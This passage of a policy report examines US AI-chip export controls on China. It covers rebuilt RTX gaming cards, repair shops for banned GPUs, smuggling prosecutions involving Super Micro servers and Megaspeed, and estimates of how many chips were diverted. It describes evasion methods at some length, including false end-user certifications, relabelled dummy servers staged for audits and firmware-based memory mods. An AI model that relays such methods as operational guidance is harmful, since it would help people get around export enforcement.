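The two sides also disagree about whether sales to China leave fewer chips for Americans. The Institute for Progress argued in 2025 that Nvidia could sell every chip it could make, so each H20 took up capacity that could have produced an H100 or B200. CSIS answers that the H200 and Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips use different manufacturing processes, packaging and memory, so cancelling H200s would not produce more Vera Rubin chips. Both can be right, because the H20 shared its die with the H100, while the H200 is a generation or more behind what American customers now want.

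Members of Congress have proposed other thresholds. A Republican bill of December 2025 would require the government to notify Congress before any chip at least as capable as the H20 is sold to adversaries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). Moolenaar had suggested a moving threshold just above the best chip China can make in quantity. Companies would still design chips to meet that threshold, but those chips would offer Chinese buyers little they could not get at home.

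To set such a threshold, BIS would need to know how much China can produce, and the estimates are weak. Moolenaar's figure of 200,000 Huawei processors for 2025 is based on output not having grown since 2024, but Huawei was reportedly aiming for 400,000. Huawei had also obtained more than two million dies from TSMC through shell companies, and the US government learned of this only afterwards.

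## Gaming cards rebuilt for AI work

BIS's October 2023 rule also required a licence to export the RTX 4090, Nvidia's fastest gaming card at the time, to China. Chinese workshops began taking the cards apart and using the parts to build cards for AI servers.

### What a gaming card lacks

The RTX 4090 has the same kind of matrix circuits as Nvidia's data-centre chips. It performs about 660 trillion 8-bit operations a second without sparsity, which gives it a TPP of about 5,285. That is a third of the H100's and 10% over the main threshold of 4,800.

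The card is further behind the H100 in other ways. It has 24 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80, and reads it at about 1,000 gigabytes a second instead of 3,300. It has no NVLink, so it exchanges data with other cards through its slot on the motherboard, at no more than 64 gigabytes a second in both directions combined, against the H100's 900. Its bulky cooler makes it fill three or four slots, so few fit in a server.

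A workshop can change the shape and add memory. It cannot add NVLink, because Nvidia left those circuits out of the processor.

### The workshops

Anticipating the rule, Nvidia had reportedly moved a large stock of RTX 4090 cards and their processors to China before it took effect, according to TechPowerUp's *Special Chinese Factories are Dismantling NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 Graphics Cards* (2023). The site's editor, btarunr, reported in *NVIDIA Readies GeForce RTX 4090 D for China* that Chinese companies then bought up the remaining inventory for AI.

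Tom's Hardware's *Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090* relays an account that a visitor to one factory posted on a Baidu forum in November 2023. Workers removed the processor and memory chips from each card, soldered them to a new board and fitted a slim, two-slot "blower" cooler. Eight slots hold four of the rebuilt cards but only two of the bulkiest originals.

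A factory manager told the Financial Times that his plant had taken apart about 1,000 cards that November and more than 4,000 in December. The main buyers were public enterprises and small AI labs that had not stockpiled enough proper accelerators, according to factory managers cited in Tom's Hardware's *Single Chinese factory reportedly repurposed over 4,000 Nvidia RTX gaming cards*. In TPP, 4,000 RTX 4090s equal about 1,300 H100s.

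One plant evidently found enough skilled workers to desolder and remount thousands of processors a month, and it quadrupled its output within weeks. Petrie expected physical attacks on a chip lock to be hard to apply to thousands of chips, but having to work on each chip by hand is a weak barrier if the work is routine and the finished product sells for thousands of dollars. The comparison is imperfect, because the workshops were not breaking a lock on the processor and nobody has published how many chips they ruined.

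Nvidia told the Financial Times that dismantling gaming cards was "not a viable way" to build data-centre clusters for AI, according to AI Business. That may be true of the largest clusters, but most of the buyers in these reports were not building clusters of that size.

### Twice the memory

Some workshops also doubled the RTX 4090's memory from 24 to 48 gigabytes. The original board holds 12 memory chips of 2 gigabytes each. A rebuilt card examined in Tom's Hardware's *Blower-style RTX 4090 48GB teardown reveals dual-sided memory configuration* had 24 chips, mounted on both sides of the board as on Nvidia's older RTX 3090.

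The parts are cheap. Tom's Hardware's *$142 upgrade kit and spare modules* describes how a technician known as VIK-on bought a bare board and cooler for $142 and took the extra memory from broken cards. He also needed leaked, modified firmware, because the firmware checks the card's identity at startup. Maruccia, in *Modders are upgrading Nvidia RTX 5080 cards to 32GB of VRAM*, thinks modders probably rely on information from the 2022 theft at Nvidia. In the formula F/n + c, the leak had covered most of F, and c was the kit, the memory and some hours of skilled work.

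The RTX 4090 D is a slightly slower version of the RTX 4090 that Nvidia made for China. Cards rebuilt with 48 gigabytes of memory cost about $2,500 there, while Nvidia's own 48-gigabyte workstation card cost $7,000, according to TweakTown's *Chinese AI, cloud firms add VRAM to RTX 40 series GPUs*. Cloud companies rented out the rebuilt cards.

The extra memory matters because a model runs much more slowly if it doesn't fit on the card. A model with 70 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, takes up 35 gigabytes, so it fits on the rebuilt card but not on the original. Doubling the memory's capacity doesn't make the memory faster, though. The card has to read all 35 gigabytes to generate each token, which takes about 35 milliseconds and limits a single user to about 28 tokens a second. An H100 takes about 11 milliseconds for the same read.

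Demand for these cards has fluctuated. In April 2025 some Chinese data centres were refurbishing idle 48-gigabyte RTX 4090 Ds and selling them as new because that paid better than renting them out, according to Tech Critter's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090D 48GB dumped by Chinese data centers*.

### The cards Nvidia reduced for China

Nvidia could keep selling high-end gaming cards in China by holding their TPP below 4,800, since the rule's lower limits cover only data-centre products. But the exemption does not account for workshops, which can turn such a card into a server card after the sale.

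For the RTX 4090 D, Nvidia switched off 11% of the cores, leaving 14,592 of 16,384, which cut the TPP to about 4,700. Nvidia kept the clock speed and memory but lowered the power limit by 25 watts. TechPowerUp heard that Nvidia would also restrict overclocking (running a chip faster than its rated speed) so that owners could not regain the lost AI performance.

Overclocking could recover some speed on at least one model. TechPowerUp reported that the Hong Kong site HKEPC overclocked an Asus card and raised its score in a graphics test from 9,846 to 10,818, above that of an ordinary RTX 4090. The disabled cores stayed off, and the remaining ones ran faster. TechPowerUp described the Asus card as an outlier, and the test did not measure AI work. To match the RTX 4090's peak arithmetic speed, the remaining cores would have to run about 12% faster.

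In the next such card, the RTX 5090 D, Nvidia left all the cores on and slowed only the AI arithmetic. It advertised 2,375 trillion AI operations a second, down from 3,352 for the RTX 5090. Both figures assume 4-bit numbers and sparsity, which doubles the advertised speed. Halving each figure and multiplying by four bits gives a TPP of 4,750 for the RTX 5090 D and 6,704 for the RTX 5090. The firmware hack that sped up older gaming cards in 2026 reportedly does not work on this generation.

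Soon after the RTX 5090 D went on sale, the United States tightened its rules and blocked it, according to Tom's Hardware France's *Nvidia humilié ?*. In August 2025 Nvidia replaced it with the RTX 5090 D V2, which has 24 gigabytes of memory instead of 32. The connection between memory and processor was also narrowed from 512 to 384 bits, so it carries data a quarter slower. The Russian reviewer Воробьев (2026), in *Обзор видеоускорителя Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090D v2*, found the card only about 5% slower than an RTX 5090 in games at high resolutions. He thought the limits mattered mainly for modern AI models.

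Workshops undid part of these cuts, even though the cuts, unlike the mining limiter, did not depend on detecting what the owner was doing. According to Telepolis.pl's *Chiny zatrzasnęły drzwi*, the workshops moved the V2's processor to new boards with modified firmware and up to 48 gigabytes of memory. A 384-bit connection supports that amount with two 2-gigabyte chips on each of its 12 channels, whereas a restored 512-bit connection would have allowed 64 gigabytes. So the workshops seem to have recovered the memory's size but not its speed.

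| Card | What Nvidia cut | What others recovered |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 D | 11% of the cores, 25 watts of power | Graphics speed on one model; memory doubled to 48 GB |
| RTX 5090 D | 29% of AI arithmetic | No known unlock |
| RTX 5090 D V2 | The same, plus 8 GB of memory and a quarter of its speed | Memory raised to 48 GB |

Chinese customs put the V2 on a list of banned goods on 15 May 2026, the Financial Times reported, citing a document and two people familiar with the decision. The Next Web's *China blocks NVIDIA’s RTX 5090D V2 imports* noted that customs had published no formal notice. Three weeks later the card maker Colorful denied that there was any such decision and said it was still making and selling the card, as Mujtaba (2026) reported in *Colorful Says China Never Actually Banned the RTX 5090 D v2*. Both accounts could be true if the ban covers imports and Colorful was using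 processors already in China.

### The RTX 5090 in 2026

Nvidia does not officially sell the full RTX 5090 in China, but workshops there have converted it for AI work since at least 2025. In October 2026 HKEPC published footage of a production line taking apart new cards from several brands, including Nvidia's own. Tom's Hardware's *Leaked video exposes how industrial-scale Chinese factories are dismantling RTX 5090s* guesses that such factories convert thousands of cards a day, though the video supports a lower figure. *Вот куда уходят все (почти) GeForce RTX 5090* (2026), a Russian report on the same footage, counts hundreds of cards in view and says they appear to keep their standard 32 gigabytes of memory.

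Sellers also advertise RTX 5090s with much more memory. One Shenzhen manufacturer offered a 96-gigabyte version for $3,888 in September 2026, when unmodified cards started at $6,000 in the United States. Tom's Hardware's *China-modified Nvidia RTX 5090 with massive 96GB of memory appears on Alibaba* pointed out that the listing specified an older type of memory at a speed nobody makes. The design is technically plausible, since Nvidia sells a 96-gigabyte workstation card with the same processor, but such a listing is poor evidence that the product exists.

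Prices are clearer evidence of demand for the ordinary RTX 5090. In Shenzhen's main electronics market, the card rose above 60,000 yuan (about $9,000) in October and fell to around 50,000 in November, after Nvidia denied reports that it might slow production, according to Mint's *Chinese traders stay confident of Nvidia GPU supply despite Jensen Huang scandal*. At the lower price, enough RTX 5090s to match an H100's TPP cost about $18,000. An actual H100 sold for $45,000 to $53,000 on the Chinese black market in 2025, according to TechSpot's *China sees surge in Nvidia AI chip repair businesses despite export bans*. The dates differ, but the gap suggests how much buyers will pay for faster memory and links.

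### Repairing banned chips

Nvidia usually replaces a faulty GPU under warranty, which normally lasts three years, but it cannot legally repair or replace a restricted chip in China. Around a dozen small Chinese companies now repair these chips instead, according to *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*, a July 2025 Reuters article carried by BNN Bloomberg.

One Shenzhen company had repaired gaming cards for 15 years before it took on AI chips in late 2024. It now repairs up to 500 a month, mostly H100s and A100s, and tests them in a room that can hold 256 servers. It charges 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per chip, which is about 3–6% of the black-market price of an H100. A second company can repair up to 200 a month and charges about 10% of the original price. Repairing the chips is legal in China.

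Industry sources told Reuters that a GPU generally runs for two to five years before it needs repair. At full capacity the two companies could repair 8,400 chips a year. If each chip came in once every two to five years, they could maintain about 17,000 to 42,000 chips. This is only a rough guide to how many restricted chips China has, because the companies stated their capacity, not their workload, and Chinese buyers could legally import A100s until September 2022.

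Withholding support adds a modest cost every few years and does little to shorten a smuggled chip's working life. Nvidia called using restricted products without its support "a nonstarter, both technically and economically", but the repair prices suggest otherwise. A chip can also outlast its circuit board. Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), an investigation by a hardware review site, found repair shops salvaging the valuable parts from dead boards of banned cards.

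### How far this route scales

Gaming cards suit work that needs only one or a few cards. They can run small and medium-sized models, adapt them to a particular task, or handle one stage of serving a larger model, such as "prefill", the arithmetic-heavy processing of the user's prompt. The RTX 5090 has 2.8 times the TPP of the H20, so it is better for prefill, while the H20 is better for generating the answer.

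Chinese technology companies bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation chips in 2026, the Financial Times reported in October. 聯合新聞網's *FT：陸企狂訂逾百萬顆NVIDIA遊戲與工作站晶片 補AI晶片缺口*, a Taiwanese account of that report, attributes the purchases to a shortage, as China expected a supply of 3.5 million domestically designed AI chips that year against demand for well over 5 million. If each Nvidia card had a TPP just under 4,800, a million of them would equal about 300,000 H100s in peak arithmetic, more than the H20 order that Washington halted in April 2025. But the total includes workstation cards that companies could buy legally and use unmodified, so it is a poor measure of the workshops' output.

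Legal cards may soon reduce demand for the workshops' rebuilt ones. Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 has as many cores as the RTX 5090 and 84 gigabytes of memory, and needs no licence for China, according to Tom's Hardware's *China’s tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500*. Chinese customers have ordered more than 6 million at about $11,400 each, mainly for inference, but Nvidia may deliver only 5–10% of that, according to the Reuters report *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* in The Indian Express. That would be 300,000 to 600,000 cards. Deliveries should start in early 2027, and the shortfall leaves plenty of demand for rebuilt cards until then.

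Gaming cards are less suited to large training runs because the connection between them is slow. Suppose several cards train a model with seven billion parameters, each on its own share of the data. After every step, they have to combine their corrections to the model, which take up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. With the usual method, each card sends about twice that amount, which takes an RTX 4090 about 0.9 seconds through its slot and an H100 about 0.06 seconds over NVLink. The RTX 5090's slot is twice as fast as the 4090's but still much slower than NVLink.

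Engineers can hide some of this delay, as DeepSeek did on the H800, but the H800's links are about six times as fast as an RTX 4090's slot. Larger models increase the delay because gaming cards have less memory, so each model has to be split over more of them. Electricity also costs more, since the three RTX 4090s needed to match one H100's peak arithmetic speed can draw 1,350 watts, against 700 for the H100. A company that wants to train a leading model therefore still has good reason to pay a smuggler for data-centre chips.

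## Smuggled servers: Super Micro, Megaspeed and other cases

American prosecutors have charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations since President Trump returned to office, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement on 16 November. The goods were allegedly worth billions of dollars. Data-centre chips usually travel inside servers, which can be as big as a refrigerator and weigh several thousand pounds. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has insisted that such machines are too big to smuggle, according to GZERO Media, but in most of these cases the smugglers left the hardware as it was and lied about who was buying it. Much of the evidence comes from charges that no court has yet tested.

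### The Super Micro case

Super Micro Computer is a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to send its servers to China without a licence. One was Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, board member and senior vice president of the company. The others were Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

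According to the indictment summarised in the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China, and told executives of a Southeast Asian company to order servers as if for the company's own use. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and shipped them through Taiwan to the company. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

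The indictment calls the buyer only "Company-1". Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, citing Bloomberg, identifies it as OBON, a Bangkok company supposedly building AI infrastructure in Thailand. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* says the servers went to Alibaba, which denies receiving them.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Invoices for similar servers in China imply a price of about $300,000 each, and the reported value of a Taiwanese shipment implies about $540,000. At those prices, $510 million would buy roughly 940 to 1,700 servers, or 7,500 to 13,600 chips at eight per server. Nvidia's launch projection for training on the H100 used 8,000 chips, so a few weeks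 of smuggling may have supplied enough for a large training cluster.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. A judge will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his trial was due to start on 2 November 2026. Chang is a fugitive. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself, and the company said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026).

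### How the scheme got past the checks

Nvidia requires buyers of its high-end servers to certify how and where they will use them. According to the indictment, the defendants and Company-1's executives got past this check with false records that named Company-1 as the end user. Such a check works only if someone at the seller is willing to question the buyer's declaration. In this case, one of Super Micro's own directors allegedly helped write the declaration and deceived the company's compliance team, among others.

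A capacity review checks whether the buyer has the buildings and electricity to run what it has ordered, which are harder to fake than a signature. At the prices above, $2.5 billion would buy between 4,600 and 8,300 servers, holding 37,000 to 67,000 chips. If each chip draws 700 watts, as an H100 can, the chips alone need 26 to 47 megawatts, and the rest of the server and the cooling add a good deal more. Officials told Bloomberg that hosting OBON's purchases would have taken 100 megawatts of data-centre space, which OBON did not have. Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres in operation.

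Company-1 could explain away this problem because it was supposedly keeping the servers in storage, and a company that is still building its data centre doesn't yet need the electricity. The storage story also made the next deception easier, because a visitor doesn't expect a boxed server to be running.

A site visit should establish whether the machines are where the buyer says. Prosecutors allege that the defendants filled the storage sites with thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working physical replicas, and staged some of them in a rented warehouse for an audit by Super Micro in August 2025. In December Sun and another broker prepared dummies for an inspection by the Commerce Department. The warehouse's surveillance cameras recorded them using a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, and repacking the dummies in Super Micro's boxes.

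Labelled dummy servers would fool an inspector who counted boxes and compared the serial numbers with the sales records, because a serial-number sticker can be put on an empty case. Switching on a random sample of machines would have exposed the dummies at once. In the formula F/n + c, a dummy adds little to c, since an empty case with a label costs far less than a server worth $300,000 or more.

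The dummies may not have fooled the government. The Justice Department describes the December staging as an attempt to pass the inspection, and prosecutors brought charges three months later. But the $510 million worth of servers had gone to China by mid-May 2025, so even a perfect inspection in August would have come about three months too late to stop the shipments.

### False labels and shell companies in the United States

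In Texas, Alan Hao Hsu and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling H100s and H200s. The US attorney called it the first conviction in an AI diversion case, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). The company had been inactive for about ten years before it started buying chips in October 2024. By May 2025 it had bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth from a supplier in North Carolina, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. More than $50 million of the money came from companies and people linked to China.

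A sale between two American companies does not need an export licence, so the government had no occasion to review Hsu before he received the chips. He acknowledged in writing that they could not leave the country without a licence. On 12 November 2024 he travelled to North Carolina to inspect the first batch. Thirteen days later the chips left for Singapore with papers describing them as "Computer Servers", and then went on to Hong Kong.

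Commerce Department agents stopped a shipment of 32 chips in Atlanta in February 2025. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth of chips still reached China, and the US attorney said agents had kept roughly $100 million worth from leaving. About a third of the order, by value, therefore got through. Hsu had paid only $53 million, which suggests that he had not yet paid for most of what the agents stopped. The seizures probably cost his backers much less than $100 million.

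In a related investigation, an undercover agent watched workers in a New Jersey warehouse replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "Sandkyan". Agents seized equipment worth more than $30 million the next day. Prosecutors charged Fanyue Gong with hiring the workers. They charged Benlin Yuan with helping to recruit people to inspect mislabelled chips and telling them not to reveal that the chips were going to China.

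In the newest of these American cases, federal authorities arrested Greg Lui in California around the start of October 2026. Prosecutors accuse him of smuggling servers worth $300 million. His company, Earthmade Computer, allegedly shipped them from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur and then to China, according to *Four DOJ Cases Trace Nvidia Chip Smuggling to China* (Dennis, 2026).

Smaller cases follow the same pattern. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* announced charges against four people in a Florida case. Dennis writes that the group used a company named like an estate agency to export 400 A100s through Malaysia and Thailand, and that law enforcement agents stopped the export of 50 H200s. The department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* alleges that three other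 people tried to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian hardware company and ship them through Thailand.

Nearly all of these cases involve Southeast Asia because the United States did not restrict shipments there as it did shipments to China. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send high-end accelerators to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, with exemptions for American companies and their subsidiaries. This lets BIS examine the buyer before the chips leave. The requirement would not have stopped Hsu, who hid what he was shipping.

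### Charges in Taiwan and Singapore

Taiwanese prosecutors have made similar allegations, but this time against someone inside Nvidia as well. In August 2026 they charged eight people over the sale of 130 Super Micro servers with Nvidia's B300 chips to a company called Feihu Technology, according to UDN's *涉轉賣高階伺服器案…法院昨開庭 被告否認犯罪、檢控隱匿*. (Tom's Hardware reports nine defendants.) The accused include a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan branch, an executive at Super Micro's Taiwanese subsidiary and a project manager at the data centre that was supposed to house the servers.

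Nvidia and Super Micro sent people to inspect the site on 10 September 2025. Prosecutors say the Nvidia manager knew that Feihu was passing off a price quotation as a lease and that the space could not support 130 servers. He allegedly hid this from Nvidia's reviewers and pressed the company to approve the sale before they had finished. If the charges are true, the capacity review was checking for the right problem but failed because an insider concealed it.

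Feihu received the servers in three stages. Prosecutors say that the original customer could not pay and that the group resold servers to two buyers in mainland China. The scheme failed when they tried to send the last 56 through Japan. Taiwanese customs required an export permit for strategic goods, and a member of the group applied for it with forged documents. By then the group had shipped 74 servers. GZERO Media puts their value at roughly $40 million. If each held eight B300s, they would equal about 2,000 H100s.

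The charges are breach of trust and forgery. Prosecutors are seeking the maximum sentence of five years in prison for the Nvidia manager. The data-centre employee denies any crime. He told the court that his company was like a landlord and that customers in the industry often move their servers.

In Singapore, prosecutors have brought 41 charges against Shi Bingzhe, a Chinese citizen who held senior positions at two companies. Between May 2024 and February 2025, the companies bought 917 servers from a local supplier, Aperia International. The authorities allege that the companies had reason to believe the servers were connected with criminal activity by Aperia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. If every server held eight chips, the companies bought about 7,300 chips. The case now involves five people and six companies. Singapore has also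 been investigating Super Micro and has complained that the company gave only limited cooperation, though Super Micro says it has been responsive, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*.

Taiwan and Singapore are enforcing their own laws in these cases, not American export law. Taiwan is prosecuting people for forging papers and for disloyalty to their employers, and Singapore is pursuing false declarations and goods tied to crime. Both can question people and open warehouses that BIS could not reach alone, but they can act only when a smuggler also breaks local law. Malaysia has required a permit to export or tranship advanced American AI chips only since July 2025.

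### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore company, founded in 2023, that rents out Nvidia chips in data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. Alibaba is one of its main customers. Renting chips outside China to Chinese companies was legal, so the company had a plausible use for very large orders. It joined Nvidia's cloud partner programme in its first year. By November 2025 it had imported about 136,000 Nvidia processors worth at least $4.6 billion, according to customs data cited by Thairath. More than half were from the newer Blackwell generation.

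Reporters have questioned whether all these chips are still in Megaspeed's data centres. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reported that US workers who went to a Malaysian technology park found the company's Nvidia products still in boxes. Epoch AI, a research group, thinks Bloomberg's reporting suggests that Megaspeed's Malaysian sites hold tens of thousands fewer chips than it imported. GZERO Media mentions an allegation that some servers ended up at a technology company in Shanghai.

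A gap between imports and installed machines is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove smuggling. Some chips could be in storage or at another site, and data centres take longer to build than servers take to arrive. The Super Micro case shows why a regulator cannot accept such explanations without checking them.

The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That month BIS agents and Singaporean police carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. When the two departments described these events in November 2026, they announced no charges.

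On 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, the Commerce Department added it and six other companies to the Entity List, its register of foreign companies that need a licence to receive American goods. The six include a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba that had lent money to Megaspeed's Malaysian arm. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion, according to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*, and will refuse licences by default. Alibaba called its subsidiary's listing "erroneous" and said the company had never diverted restricted chips, according to Reuters' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

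The listing may not add much. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on export controls, noted that the department had omitted a designation that extends a listing to many foreign-made goods. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips, so he thought the listing would hardly affect Megaspeed's supply. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says, however, that a separate rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made. That seems right for the most important chips and would leave a gap only for weaker ones.

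Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls, and it has hired an American law firm to inventory all its chips. Malaysia's prime minister said there was no evidence that Megaspeed's hardware had left the country, although his trade ministry is still investigating. According to Crypto News Navigator, Nvidia has said that it found no sign of diversion and that Megaspeed has no Chinese shareholders. But C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that traces illicit trade, describes a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China.

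### Legal resale inside China

Once a smuggled chip is in China, people can trade it fairly openly. The American rules can cover transfers within a foreign country, but the United States cannot enforce them in China, and Chinese law does not forbid local vendors from selling the chips. A buyer can sign an ordinary contract, receive a tax invoice and send a faulty chip to one of the repair companies in Shenzhen.

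American investigators therefore have their best chance of catching a smuggler before the goods enter China. After that, they cannot seize the goods or rely on a local inspector, and a buyer has no reason to fear a police raid. But legal trade also leaves records, some of which outsiders can read.

C4ADS searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. They bought the chips through companies without credentials, as part of larger contracts worth millions of dollars. Trade data also showed 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, going through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

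Tax records have exposed a much larger trade. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs* describes invoices from China's tax authority for servers that the Chinese company Sharetronic sold to a subsidiary in Shenzhen. The invoices list 276 Super Micro and 32 Dell servers, totalling $92 million. Every chip those models could have contained needed an American licence at the time.

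These records prove that restricted chips are in use in China, which American customs forms cannot prove, but they provide much less evidence of how the chips got there. The Sharetronic invoices don't identify the exact chips or the original supplier. The university contracts lead back to an obscure reseller, and the person who broke American law may be several sales further up the chain.

The records are also badly incomplete. C4ADS counted only chips that a document mentioned by name, and says its findings almost certainly understate the trade. Everything it found totals about $15 million, or 3% of what the Super Micro defendants allegedly sent to China in a few weeks. The Chinese authorities could also make such records harder to see if the publicity became inconvenient.

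### Whether Nvidia should have noticed

Nobody has charged Nvidia with helping smugglers, and the company says it follows the law. The dispute is about how much it should have suspected. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department, said he had "never felt like we got a straight answer" about how Southeast Asia could use so many chips without serving customers in China. Officials make the same complaint about OBON, because it ordered more chips than its power supply could run.

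Nvidia replied that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country is "an opportunity for America, not a 'red flag' to be feared". It also argued that a young company can borrow against its servers, and that owning them helps it get data-centre space. On this view, a buyer without enough electricity to run its servers is simply at an early stage.

Many honest data-centre companies order chips before their buildings are finished, so a rule against selling to them would hurt legitimate customers. But an honest start-up has little reason to take delivery of billions of dollars' worth of servers before it can plug them in, because they lose value every month they sit unused. A seller could accept the order and delay shipment until the site had power.

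Nvidia's own procedures also weaken its argument. In the Taiwanese case, its reviewers visited the data centre, and the alleged crime was partly to hide from them that the site was too small. Nvidia evidently treated capacity as relevant to that sale, at least by September 2025.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asked in November 2026 whether Nvidia had known its client, and referred to buyers that were "obviously pass-through shell companies". At a hearing on 3 December, senators from both parties questioned Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang about smuggling and Megaspeed (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang conceded that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. He placed the problem far down the supply chain, with "our customer's customer's customer", and maintained that Megaspeed had not diverted any hardware,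 according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*.

His description fits the Chinese resale market better than it fits OBON, which bought directly from Super Micro, a company Nvidia supplies. It doesn't fit the Taiwanese charges at all, because they concern an Nvidia manager.

According to GZERO Media, Nvidia and Super Micro often leave inspections to local salespeople. Because these salespeople gain from the sale, they have a reason not to inspect closely. A separate team with no stake in the sale would be an obvious improvement. Nvidia has since appointed a new chief compliance officer, set up a board committee on export controls and told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. It is also introducing software to track its chips.

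### What BIS has to work with

BIS is small for the amount of trade it polices. Congress gave it about $191 million for the 2025 fiscal year, for all export controls, not only those on chips. The servers that the Super Micro defendants allegedly sent to China in a few weeks in spring 2025 were worth more than two and a half times as much. One BIS export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia in 2025. These officers visit foreign buyers, and they generally need the local government's cooperation, which Singapore gave BIS in the Megaspeed case.

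Because so few people work on them, investigations are slow compared with the trade they are meant to stop. The Super Micro scheme allegedly began around October 2023, and prosecutors announced charges in March 2026, about two and a half years later. Hsu's smaller and clumsier operation lasted seven months before his arrest.

The two departments point out that monetary penalties in export cases have risen eighteen-fold since the Biden administration. Conspiring to break export law also carries up to 20 years in prison. The risk of prison should deter an executive in California, but it is a weaker threat to a broker who never enters the United States and no threat to the buyer in China.

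More staff would not eliminate all of the delay, because some of it is political. Before it listed Megaspeed, the Commerce Department had added no company to the Entity List since October 2025. Reuters reported in June 2026 that the administration was holding back more than 100 companies already flagged as security risks, including DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

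## How many chips got through and how much it mattered

Court cases cover only detected smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate the total smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is about a third of all the AI computing power in China. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

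### Two counts of the same chips

A smuggled chip has to leave lawful channels and then reach a buyer in China, so the number diverted should roughly match the number bought. Epoch AI therefore estimated each number separately.

The first count covers 12 publicly reported cases from 2024 and 2025, involving about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Super Micro accounts for 141,000 H100-equivalents and Megaspeed for 111,000, together 89% of the total. The Megaspeed figure represents about 50,000 chips, the difference between the company's known imports and the roughly 86,000 chips Nvidia catalogued at Megaspeed's sites.

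Epoch AI then discounted these numbers. The indictment says that most of the $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers went to China but doesn't give a total, so the model allows for anything from half to all of them. For Megaspeed, the range is from zero to 50,000 chips. A further discount of about 20% accounts for false or exaggerated reports.

The last correction raises the total to account for undetected smuggling. Epoch AI assumed that reporters and investigators had detected about 25% of it, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It expected a higher rate than for some other illegal trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes their earlier sales. The first count came to about 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

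The second count multiplies the number of sellers in China by the chips each one sells. In the summer of 2024, the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors online, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips. Some sellers handled dozens of chips a month, and one described a single order for 2,000. Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, most of them selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It raised the upper limit for the months in 2025 when Washington blocked the H20, because one seller reportedly handled almost $400 million of chips in that time.

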